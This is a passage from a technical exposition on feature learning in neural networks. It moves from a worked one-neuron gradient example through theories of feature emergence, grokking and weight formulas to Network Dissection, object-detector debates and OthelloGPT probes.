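In the small example below, the inputs record whether each of four objects has a curve, a straight edge and a red surface. The network is a single neuron, $f(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, with outgoing weight $a = 0.1$ and incoming weights $w = (0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$. The loss is the average of $\tfrac12 (y - f(x))^2$ over the objects, and the step size is 1. With this loss, the prediction error is $r(x) = y - f(x)$.

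| Object | Curve | Straight edge | Red | Label $y$ | Output $f(x)$ | Error $r(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Crate | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.002 | −1.002 |
| Door | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.001 | −1.001 |

The neuron fires weakly on everything, so all four objects contribute to the update. The credit for each is $a\,r(x)$, which gives

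$$\Delta w = \tfrac14 \sum_x 0.1\, r(x)\, x = 0.025 \times (1.997,\ -2.003,\ -0.004) \approx (0.05,\ -0.05,\ 0).$$

After one step the weights are about $(0.06, -0.04, 0.01)$. The totals before ReLU are now 0.07 for the wheel, 0.06 for the clock, −0.03 for the crate and −0.04 for the door, so the neuron fires only on the curved objects. The weight for red hardly changed, because the wheel raised it and the crate lowered it by almost the same amount.

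If the outgoing weight had started at −0.1, every credit would have had the opposite sign, and the same step would have produced $(-0.04, 0.06, 0.01)$, a detector of straight edges. In a real network, the random starting values determine which kind of detector a neuron becomes. This task requires both kinds, because a neuron with a positive outgoing weight cannot produce the −1 required for crates and doors.

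Once the crate no longer makes the neuron fire, nothing offsets the wheel's push toward red. If we keep training $a$ and $w$ together, the weights after eight steps are about $(0.89, -0.20, 0.24)$, so the neuron detects curves but also responds noticeably to red. By then the red crate makes the neuron fire again, with a large error, and the ninth step takes the weights to about $(0.92, -0.44, -0.01)$. The crate therefore removes the unwanted response to red, but only after it has wrongly made the neuron fire.

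Now suppose that both curved objects are red and neither straight one is. Curvature and redness then have the same value on every training example, so they receive exactly the same update. One step gives about $(0.06, -0.04, 0.06)$, and the two weights stay equal however long training continues. The neuron classifies the training objects as well as before, but a new red crate makes it fire, and a grey clock gets only half the response of a red one. The labels reward whatever separates the classes in this dataset, and they can't distinguish the property people had in mind from another that always accompanies it. (Networks trained on real photographs also learn such shortcuts.)

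### How layers build on one another

The example assumed an input that already represented curves. InceptionV1 had to learn that representation, which seems circular at the start of training because a hidden neuron's input depends on earlier weights, its credit depends on later weights, and all of these weights are random.

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analyses how a network with one hidden layer escapes from this state. At first the gradient reaching the hidden neurons is noise, and mostly the output layer learns, making what use it can of random hidden features. As it does so, its weights come to reflect the labels, and the credit for training example $i$ becomes approximately

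$$s_j(x_i) \;\propto\; \sum_{i'} (\tilde y_i \cdot \tilde y_{i'})\; a_j(x_{i'}),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the label of example $i$ written as a list, with 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere, minus the average label. The product $\tilde y_i \cdot \tilde y_{i'}$ is positive for two examples of the same class and typically negative for two of different classes. A neuron therefore earns credit on an example if it already fires on others with the same label. A random neuron that happens to respond slightly more to clocks than to doors will have this small difference amplified.

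Tian sketches how this might extend to deeper networks. While the upper layers are still random, they distort the credit they pass down, giving some examples too much influence and others too little. The lowest layer can use it anyway because it is the only hidden layer whose input is the real image. It learns first, which gives the layer above meaningful input, and so on upward. Connections that skip layers help by bringing a less distorted signal to the bottom, and InceptionV1's two extra classifiers presumably helped for a similar reason. How nearby layers then adjust to each other still needs detailed analysis.

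In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026), the layer-by-layer process becomes an explicit recipe. Take a task with two classes, labelled with positive and negative numbers $y$ that average zero. Besides the direction most correlated with the label, each layer looks for directions $v$ of length 1 that maximise

$$\left|\, \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, \big(v \cdot h(x_i)\big)^2 \right|,$$

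where $h$ is the output of the layer below. This favours features whose strength, positive or negative, differs between the classes. Because $v$ has a fixed length, it also favours features that are simple to compute from $h$. The recipe then passes the selected features through a random nonlinear layer and repeats the search on the result.

Depth helps because a feature that is complicated for one layer can be simple for a later one. Detecting an arc from pixels is complicated because the pixel values change with the arc's exact position and with which side is dark. If a layer's inputs already detect lines regardless of these details, the arc is close to a weighted sum of those inputs. The account of Dandi and colleagues therefore suggests why curve detectors would come after line detectors, provided that lines alone help predict the label. This kind of layerwise search has difficulty finding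 features that are useless on their own and help only in combination.

Dandi and colleagues tested the recipe on small photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. With few examples or few training steps, it made fewer test errors than networks trained by gradient descent one layer at a time. However, they derive the recipe from gradient descent under the strong assumptions that the layers learn in sequence and that the initial weights are vanishingly small, with each layer's weights far smaller than those of the layer below.

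### Alternating Gradient Flows

The size of the initial weights matters because a network can reduce its loss without forming new features. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, repeats an earlier experiment in which a network of 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When the researchers multiplied the large network's output by 0.1, its neurons had to change a lot to fit the target, and their weights gathered around the directions of the three neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, but the loss still fell because tiny changes across many random neurons were enough to reduce it. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy.

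Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, work at the rich extreme, where all weights start close to zero, and predict which features form, in what order and when. Their networks have two layers of weights, so the output is a sum of contributions $f_i(x) = a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$ from the hidden neurons, where $\sigma$ is ReLU or another nonlinear function. At any moment some neurons are *active* and the rest are *dormant*, meaning so small that they have almost no effect on the output. The *utility* of a dormant neuron is the expected product of its output and the prediction error:

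$$U_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, f_i(x)\; r(x)\,\big], \qquad r(x) = y(x) - \sum_{j\ \text{active}} f_j(x).$$

With several outputs, the product is a sum over them. Utility is high if the neuron's output is positive where the network's answer is too low and negative where the answer is too high. In the four-object example, the neuron's utility starts at zero because the neuron fires as much on the crate and the door as on the wheel and the clock. After one step, its utility rises to about 0.003.

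Gradient descent turns a dormant neuron's weights toward higher utility and also makes them larger. Write $\theta$ for the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ for their overall size. For a ReLU neuron, the size grows according to

$$\frac{d\lVert\theta\rVert}{dt} = 2\eta\,\lVert\theta\rVert\; U\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

The neuron's growth compounds at a rate set by the utility of its current direction. A tiny neuron takes a long time to grow large enough to affect the output, and in the meantime it can settle on a useful direction. Tiny neurons don't affect one another during this phase, because they interact only through the prediction error and are all too small to change it.

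Eventually one neuron reaches a size of about 1 and becomes active. The loss drops sharply, and the active neurons adjust together until they can't reduce it any further. This changes $r(x)$, so the remaining dormant neurons now maximize a different utility. Errors the network has already corrected no longer contribute to utility, so the next neuron tends to learn something different. The loss curve looks like a staircase, with long flat stretches while dormant neurons change direction and a drop each time one of them grows.

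Kunin and colleagues proved that their procedure matches gradient descent, in the limit of vanishing initial weights and tiny steps, for a very simple model in which each input has its own pair of weights. For other networks they compare its predictions with simulations, and the general case remains unproved. The restriction to two layers is a more serious limitation for explaining curve detectors, which form several layers into a deep network. In practice, loss also often falls smoothly. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may consist of many small steps, which is plausible, but quite different accounts could also fit it.

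### Waves in a network that adds

The theory's most impressive result concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 20-hour clock, 15 plus 8 is 3. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on this task had neurons whose weights rise and fall in regular waves across the numbers. These are called Fourier features, after the method of writing any repeating pattern as a sum of waves. As with the curve detectors, nobody trained the networks to form these features, but modular addition is simple enough for a full derivation.

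Kunin and colleagues choose a template, a list of $p$ values, and represent the number $a$ by rotating the template $a$ places. The network receives the rotated templates for $a$ and $b$, written $x_a$ and $x_b$, and must output the template rotated by $a + b$. Each hidden neuron computes

$$f_i = (u_i \cdot x_a + v_i \cdot x_b)^2\; w_i .$$

The template is itself a sum of waves, and the Fourier coefficient $\hat x[k]$ measures the strength of the wave that repeats $k$ times. The researchers proved that a dormant neuron has maximum utility when $u$, $v$ and $w$ are all cosine waves with the frequency $\xi$ of the template's strongest wave. For weights of length 1, the maximum is

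$$U^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27p^3}}\;\big|\hat x[\xi]\big|^3 ,$$

and there are no lesser peaks on which a neuron could get stuck. A neuron from almost any random start therefore ends up with one clean frequency. Waves are useful here because of a school identity,

$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos \omega a\,\cos \omega b - \sin \omega a\,\sin \omega b,$$

and the squaring step in each neuron supplies the products on the right.

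Several neurons then share that frequency, with their waves shifted by different amounts so that unwanted terms cancel. Six neurons are enough to reach the lowest loss that the frequency allows. The utility of the remaining neurons then has the same form minus that frequency, so the next group learns the next strongest wave. In a test with $p = 20$ and 18 neurons, the template contained three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. By the theory's formula, each wave lowers the loss by $|\hat x[\xi]|^2/p$, so the drops here are 5, 1.25 and about 0.3.

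The ordering by size depends on the choice of template. The more common version of the task represents each number as a list of zeros with a single 1, and such a list contains all frequencies at equal strength. Coefficient size then can't determine which frequency comes first, so presumably the random initial weights do.

### When the same signal produces memorisation

Modular addition became popular among theorists because of *grokking*, in which a network fits all its training examples but fails on new ones, and then, after much more training, suddenly succeeds on those as well. Tian explains this delay with the account of credit given above. The output layer first fits the training examples using random hidden features, and the useful hidden features come later. While the hidden neurons still learn independently, each one climbs its own energy function,

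$$\mathcal{E}(w_j) = \tfrac12\, \big\lVert \tilde Y^{\top} \sigma(X w_j) \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and those of $\tilde Y$ are their centred labels. The energy is large when the neuron's activations are strongly associated with the labels. Its peaks are the features that can form. For addition on a clock with an odd number $M$ of hours, and neurons that square their totals, Tian proved that every peak is a wave of a single frequency.

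A random sample of roughly $M \log M$ of the $M^2$ possible sums is enough, up to a constant factor, to keep the peaks in place. With much less data, the peaks shift toward memorisation. In the extreme case where every training sum has the same answer, the best squaring neuron responds to the most frequent pair of numbers. Between these cases, both kinds of peak can exist. On a clock of 127 hours with 20% of the sums available, Tian's networks learned waves when trained with small steps and memorised when trained with larger ones. The memorising solutions had the higher energy, so the incentive can be stronger for a feature that is useless outside the training set.

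In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) also find a threshold in a setting without clock arithmetic, where the label depends on only a few hidden directions in the input. They derive how many examples per input dimension a class of two-layer networks needs to learn those directions.

Tian's theory also explains why a network that has fitted its training set may stop forming features. If the output layer drives the prediction error to zero using random hidden features, no error is left to improve them. Weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, prevents a perfect fit, so some error keeps flowing back. In an experiment on a 71-hour clock with 2,016 training sums, grokking occurred with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it. Tian notes that a small initial output layer or slower fitting can also give the hidden layer enough signal.

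Later in training, neurons with similar activations push each other apart, and once the hidden layer has learned some frequencies, the energy has peaks only at the missing ones. Kunin and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a different starting point, which makes it more convincing that a shared prediction error leads neurons to learn different features. But Tian's description of the peaks relies on the symmetry of clock arithmetic and similar tasks. Researchers can write down the energy function for photographs too, but nobody knows what its peaks are.

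### Two formulas for the finished weights

Another line of theory looks for a relation that the weights satisfy after training, whatever path they took. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the weights of a layer's neurons. The Gram matrix $W^\top W$ records which inputs the layer weights heavily, and which it weights heavily together. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this matrix follows the inputs' influence on the network's output $f$. Their Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) is

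$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \left( \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_h f(x_i)\, \nabla_h f(x_i)^\top \right)^{\!\alpha},$$

where $\nabla_h f$ lists how much the output changes when each input to the layer changes slightly, and $\alpha$ is a positive power. The matrix in brackets is the average gradient outer product. Its leading directions are those in which a small change to the data has the largest average effect on the output.

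This relation holds trivially for the single neuron in the four-object example. Wherever the neuron fires, the gradient is $a\,w$, so both sides are multiples of $w w^\top$ even before training. The ansatz is informative only for layers with several neurons. Simon and colleagues call it "heuristic and inexact", but note that it often predicts the main directions of the first-layer weights strikingly well.

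Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the relation for networks of $L$ layers without nonlinear steps, with $\alpha = 1/L$, if adjacent layers start out balanced in size or if weight decay balances them during training. They also found a simple ReLU network that breaks it. The target is $\max(0,x_1) + \max(0,x_2)$, and two neurons reproduce it exactly, one for each input, so $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, the average gradient outer product is

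$$\frac14 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

because both inputs are positive a quarter of the time. No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. The two neurons are perfectly clean features, and the ansatz gets them wrong.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the guess with a derivation. Suppose that training includes weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and has reached a point where the gradient is zero. The push from the data must then exactly balance the shrinkage, so that, in the notation used above,

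$$w_j = \frac1\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, s_j(x)\; \mathbf{1}[a_j(x)>0]\; h(x)\, \Big].$$

The finished weights of a neuron are thus an average of its inputs, each weighted by the credit the neuron still earns on it. Combining these equations for all neurons in the layer gives the theorem:

$$W^\top W = -\frac1\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \nabla_h \ell(x)\; h(x)^\top \,\Big],$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the loss on training input $x$. The ansatz uses only the output's sensitivity to its inputs, whereas the theorem uses the gradient of the loss and the inputs themselves. It needs no adjustable power, and it applies to any layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix.

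On fully connected five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, the two sides of the theorem were generally more closely correlated at the end of training than the two sides of the ansatz. Boix-Adsera and colleagues then built a dataset to make the two formulas' predictions differ as much as possible. The target was $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, and nearly every example was the point $(1,1,0,0)$. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ affect the output there, so the ansatz predicts that the weights concentrate on them. But the network needs larger weights for $x_3x_4$, whose coefficient is fifty times as large. The theorem's prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the trained weights, compared with less than 0.068 for the ansatz's prediction.

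The two formulas are nearly interchangeable on ordinary data. The researchers used each to reweight the inputs of a kernel method, which makes predictions from the similarity between examples and has no neurons. Accuracy averaged over 120 tabular datasets was 85.2% with the theorem, 85.1% with the ansatz, and 83.7% with a kernel that learned no features. So both formulas pick out input directions that help prediction.

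The theorem follows from the gradient being zero, so it holds wherever training stops at zero gradient, even if the network has merely memorised its data. It also explains little about how features develop. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the theorem's two sides was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end.

### What remains unexplained about an image classifier

None of these theories predicts that InceptionV1 would form ten curve neurons in block 3b, or that they would prefer a radius of around 60 pixels. Deriving such facts would require a mathematical description of photographs comparable to the Fourier description of a template, and Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the field's open problems. They also see no unified theory for networks that are both deep and nonlinear. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear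 Networks* (2026) studies networks without nonlinear steps because explicit formulas for what deep networks learn are otherwise hard to obtain. Such networks can't form curve detectors that ignore which side is dark, because reversing light and dark would reverse the response.

The theories also leave open why a feature should belong to a single neuron. If we replace a layer's weights $W$ with $QW$, where $Q$ is a rotation that mixes the neurons, the Gram matrix doesn't change, because $(QW)^\top(QW) = W^\top W$. A layer with ten clean curve neurons and a layer with the same information spread across all its neurons can therefore have the same Gram matrix, and neither the ansatz nor the theorem, in the forms above, distinguishes them. Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive a companion formula for $WW^\top$, which does depend on the individual neurons, but it also holds at every stopping point.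 In networks without nonlinear steps, Kunin and colleagues had to replace neurons with directions in their analysis, since mixing the neurons doesn't change what such a network computes. Single neurons must get their special role from the nonlinear steps or from some other part of the training.

The update rule also doesn't favour features that people can name. The credit $s_j(x)$ depends on prediction errors and outgoing weights, and the rest of the formula depends on the inputs. If we relabel the "curve" column in the four-object example as "faint checkerboard left by the camera", every number stays the same. Even the waves in modular addition are easy to name only because mathematicians had studied them for two centuries. A reader unfamiliar with them might see 18 neurons with wobbly, unrelated weights.

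Simon and colleagues argue that nobody can write down a formula that separates cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. They also argue that a theory stated in terms of weights and gradients is too low-level to settle what a feature means. Theorists have no agreed formal definition of a feature either. The gradient does explain why an inner neuron comes to respond to something that helps prediction. Curves help a network recognize wheels and clocks, and people have a word for them, but gradient descent would also favor an equally predictive pattern of pixels that nobody had noticed.

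## Which features form, and how far the task decides

If the training signal from the labels shapes inner neurons, a network should form features that help with its task, and a different task should produce different features. An object classifier is a poor test of this for features more complex than curves. InceptionV1, for example, may have formed a dog detector because its labels include 120 dog breeds, which is close to an explicit incentive to detect dogs. A scene classifier is a better test because its labels name places, such as bedrooms and bookstores, but not the objects inside them.

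### Object detectors in a scene classifier

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two networks with the AlexNet architecture. One had learned to recognise 1,000 ImageNet object categories from 1.3 million photographs, and the other 205 kinds of place from 2.4 million. Scenes make the results easier to interpret because their parts are things people can name. People would recognise detectors for a bedroom's bed, lamp and walls if they formed. With faces, nobody knows which parts a network ought to detect, since the useful ones may not be the eyes, nose and mouth.

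The researchers first tested which objects the scene classifier relied on. They took photographs in which people had outlined every object and removed the objects one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduced the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedroom pictures, but the wall remained in only 28%. A bookcase remained in 96% of the bookstore pictures.

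To study single neurons, the researchers found the images that excited each one most. They then covered small patches of each image, at about 5,000 positions, to locate the region responsible. Paid online workers looked at 60 such regions per neuron, described what they had in common and marked any that didn't fit. The researchers kept the neurons for which more than 75% of the regions fitted the description, which made up about 60% of each layer.

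The last convolutional stage of the scene classifier has 256 neurons. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp neuron preferred a different type of lamp. The network trained to name objects had 15 dog detectors among its 256 neurons, but fewer object detectors overall than the scene classifier.

The network might form detectors for buildings and lamps because they appear most often, or because they best distinguish one scene from another. Zhou and colleagues compared these explanations using 8,220 fully annotated photographs. For each object, they counted the kinds of scene for which it was the most informative clue. The number of neurons that detected an object had a correlation of 0.84 with this count and 0.54 with how often the object appeared.

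The account of credit would predict this. A wall detector fires in bedrooms, offices and restaurants, so the credit it receives in one kind of room tends to cancel the credit it receives in another, as happened with redness in the four-object example. But the comparison doesn't fully separate the two measures, which probably overlap because an object has to appear fairly often to be the best clue to anything.

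The other 115 neurons at this stage detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these neurons may respond to textures or parts, or that the network may not have finished learning. An object's usefulness for the task therefore predicts fairly well whether it gets a detector, but not whether a given neuron will detect an object.

### Network Dissection and the comparison of tasks

Asking people about every neuron is slow, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They assembled a set of images with labels for almost 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron $k$, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole set. Let $M_k(x)$ be the region of image $x$ above this threshold, and $L_c(x)$ the region labelled with concept $c$.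 The score is the area that the two regions share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if its intersection over union (IoU) score for that concept is above 0.04. A layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts its neurons detect.

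A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds, because the highest possible score is often low. Suppose a concept covers 5% of all pixels. A neuron whose strongest responses all fell on the concept would score only 0.10, because its region is a tenth the size of the concept's, while a neuron that responded at random would score about 0.005. To reach 0.04, about 42% of the neuron's region must fall on the concept. A neuron can therefore count as a detector, and do far better than chance, even though most of its strongest responses fall on something else.

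Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the score is more reliable for comparing networks than for describing one neuron. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for neurons that people could interpret, compared with 91% of the labels written by other people. The method also misses any feature whose concept is not on its list.

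Bau and colleagues then compared AlexNet-style networks trained on different tasks. Scene classification produced the most detectors, more than object classification. Other networks were trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles cut from photographs, ordering video frames, or predicting the sound that accompanies a picture. These networks formed many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The network that predicted sounds did form some object detectors, perhaps because recognising people and cars helps in guessing what a scene sounds like.

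Another network, which learned to add colour to grey photographs, formed almost no colour detectors. Texture detectors dominated, which fits the task, since a network has to recognise the texture of grass to colour a lawn. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons represent what the task requires. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the network never received any colour and so couldn't have told a red car from a blue one, whatever its task.

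*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, added a network trained to write captions, which formed many object detectors. Captions name objects, so this task falls somewhere between classifying scenes and learning from object labels.

The scene and object classifiers also learned from different photographs, which may partly explain why they differ. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) avoided this problem by using the same ImageNet photographs and architecture throughout and changing only the labels. To make the labels, they found the directions in which an already trained network's activations varied most and split the photographs in half along each one. Three splits give eight classes, so each label carries at most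 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for one of 1,000 names.

Mehta and Bonner found that networks trained to sort photographs into as few as eight classes matched the responses of higher visual areas in people and macaques at least as well as a network trained on all 1,000 classes. When they split the photographs by simple pixel statistics, the match was worse than for an untrained network. The kind of category therefore seems to matter far more than the number of categories. The coarse labels came from another trained network and may have passed on some of what it had learned, but broad categories that the researchers defined by hand gave similar results. They compared whole layers, so their results don't show which individual features formed.

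### When detectors appear, and what happens when the task changes

Bau and colleagues found that detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps in a scene classifier trained for 300,000 steps. Each step used 256 photographs, so the network had just finished its first pass through its 2.4 million training photographs. The last convolutional layer didn't go through an earlier phase of detecting textures or materials.

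Individual neurons changed what they detected during training. Zhou and colleagues followed six neurons and found one that responded to snowy mountains by step 2,446. Two others first detected roads and later detected cars and airplanes. This is probably because a neuron that fires on roads and runways also fires on many photographs where detecting a car or airplane would help the network do its task.

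They also took networks that had finished training on one task and trained them further on the other. When the object classifier learned scenes, 139 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer kept their concept, and 135 did when the scene classifier learned objects. Some of the changes clearly followed the new task. Two dog detectors came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals, and a neuron for white dogs came to detect waterfalls.

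A network's features depend on its earlier training as well as its present task. Of the 117 neurons that changed when the object classifier learned scenes, 47 switched to detecting a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. Only eight switched to a concept with no clear similarity. Training proceeds in small steps, so a white-dog detector can become a waterfall detector more easily than it can become a detector for something that looks less like a white dog.

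### Removing the neurons

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a network uses its detectors by removing neurons from VGG-16, which had been trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Neuron 150 of the 512 in its last convolutional layer detected airplanes, although the training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". On ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen, a threshold on this neuron's activation separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else.

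The researchers removed a neuron by setting its output to zero, without retraining the network. They measured how accurately the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing would be right half the time. For each kind of scene, they ranked the neurons by how much removing them lowered accuracy on training photographs, then measured the effect of removal on new photographs.

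The four most important neurons for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With the other 492 removed instead, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy but recognised little else. The other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a scene cut accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the 492 least important cut it by only 3.6 percentage points.

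For object-like features, this supplies much of the evidence that claim B needs and that nobody had collected for the curve neurons. But the researchers chose these neurons for their importance, so the experiment would have come out the same if each scene had depended on 20 neurons with no describable function. The evidence linking meaning to importance is a correlation, in that neurons important to many scenes also had higher IoU scores.

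Bau and colleagues partly filled this gap by choosing neurons by concept in a generator, a network that produces pictures. Theirs had learned from photographs of churches without any labels. When they removed the 20 neurons that best matched trees, the area of trees in the pictures fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same and the generator filled in walls that the trees had hidden. When they forced 20 door neurons on, doors appeared on buildings but almost never in the sky. However, a generator's neurons help to draw objects rather than detect them, so the result applies to classifiers only by analogy.

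### Whether these neurons deserve the name "object detector"

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that there are none. They recorded AlexNet's activations on 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly, and compared several ways of measuring how selective a neuron is. Their clearest example is a neuron in one of the later layers. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies, so it passes the 75% test that Zhou and colleagues used in 2014. But those 59 are only about 5% of the 1,241 butterfly photographs, and 72 of the remaining butterfly photographs don't activate the neuron at all.

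Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but also lets in more other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest *informedness*, which is the share of butterfly images above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. The best value was 0.82. At that threshold, more than 99% of the images that activated the neuron did not show butterflies.

Gale and colleagues also examined the neurons with the best Network Dissection scores for buses in three networks. None passed the 75% test, and for one neuron, the 60 photographs that activated it most included no buses. They conclude that such neurons respond to unknown features that correlate weakly with an object.

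The figure of 99% mostly reflects how rare butterflies are. An informedness of 0.82 means that at most 18% of the other images exceeded the threshold, but the other images outnumber the butterflies by about 580 to 1. The airplane neuron in VGG-16 would do no better on this measure. Its balanced accuracy of 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, below the butterfly neuron's 0.82. If it errs at the same rate on airplanes and on other objects, then among 1,000 photographs with one from each ImageNet class, it would pick out one or two airplanes and about 144 other things. The two teams therefore report rather similar neurons, but one team tested with equal numbers of airplanes and other objects, while the other kept ImageNet's proportions.

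A low hit rate is also less of a problem than a high rate of false alarms, because several neurons may share an object, as the six lamp neurons do, and each will then miss most examples. False alarms reduce what the OpenAI team, in its study of curve neurons, called purity. By that standard, Gale and colleagues have the better case. The term "object detector" suggests that a neuron's activation is enough to tell whether the object is present, which isn't true of these neurons.

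They acknowledge that the choice of name is "a terminological point", and that removing the most selective neurons tends to harm recognition of the matching objects more than recognition of other objects. To explain what the task decides, it is enough to say that the neurons supply uncertain evidence about objects, that later layers combine this evidence, and that removing a few particular neurons destroys the network's ability to recognise a scene. Gradient descent can strengthen a neuron long before the neuron detects an object reliably, and the neuron may never become a reliable detector.

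### Features with no use for the next prediction

Some networks form features that don't help with the prediction they are making. The clearest cases come from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words, and at each position predicts the next token. It keeps a list of activations for every position. Information moves between positions only through a step called attention, in which each position takes in activations from itself and earlier positions, never later ones. The network uses the same weights at every position.

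Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a feature useless at a position if an optimal predictor of the next token could do without it. To explain why such features form, they divide the gradient into three parts. Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. Pick a position $i$ and a layer, and let $\bar L_j$ be the same loss when training treats the activations at that place as constants, so that no gradient can pass through them. Then

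$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla \bar L_i}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j>i} \big(\nabla L_j - \nabla \bar L_j\big)}_{\text{pre-cached}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j} \nabla \bar L_j}_{\text{shared}} .$$

The direct part favors activations that help predict the next token. The pre-cached part favors activations that help at later positions, which can read them through attention. The shared part doesn't pass through the activations at $i$. It changes the weights because of their effects elsewhere, and since every position uses the same weights, the activations at $i$ change too. The split is exact because the $\bar L_j$ terms cancel.

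Two toy tasks show what the indirect parts contribute. In each, a two-layer transformer reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three and then has to predict ten more. In Majority, the last ten tokens all repeat the most frequent token among the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often came right after the token A. A natural solution to the second task is for the first layer to mark every position that follows an A, and for the second layer to count the tokens at the marked positions. The marks don't help the network predict the next token while it is still reading the first ten, because those tokens are random.

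Rofin and colleagues blocked the pre-cached part by stopping gradients from passing between positions, and the shared part by giving the first ten positions their own weights. Probes recovered the useless features least well from networks with both parts blocked, and restoring either part improved recovery. In Conditioned Majority, accuracy on the first token after the random ones was 99% to 100% with pre-caching and 76% without it, because without it the first layer wasn't trained to make the marks that the second layer needed. In Majority, accuracy stayed at 96% or above in every version, since the network can count the original tokens directly at later positions.

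### The board inside OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT is a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The original network, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), has eight layers and 25.3 million parameters, and learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of squares played, but researchers found directions in its activations that track what is on each square. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that changing the activations along these directions changes the moves the network predicts.

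A probe could score well here even if the network had not computed the board, because the list of moves already reveals much of it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested a decoder that used who had placed each disc but ignored all flips. It was right about 80% of the time. A linear probe for whether a square was black, white or empty did worse, at 74%. But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reached 99%, against 81% for the decoder.

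The task gives a natural reason for this difference. The rules for a legal move are the same for both players when the discs are described as "mine" and "theirs", and the network uses the same weights to predict both players' moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes also recover the board in this form from networks trained on games with altered rules.

On any given turn, many discs have no effect on which moves are legal. An optimal predictor could ignore them for that turn, but OthelloGPT represents them anyway, although less reliably. To find out why, Rofin and colleagues trained a smaller, six-layer version on about 5 million games. They called a disc useful if flipping it would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. A useless disc can become useful a few turns later.

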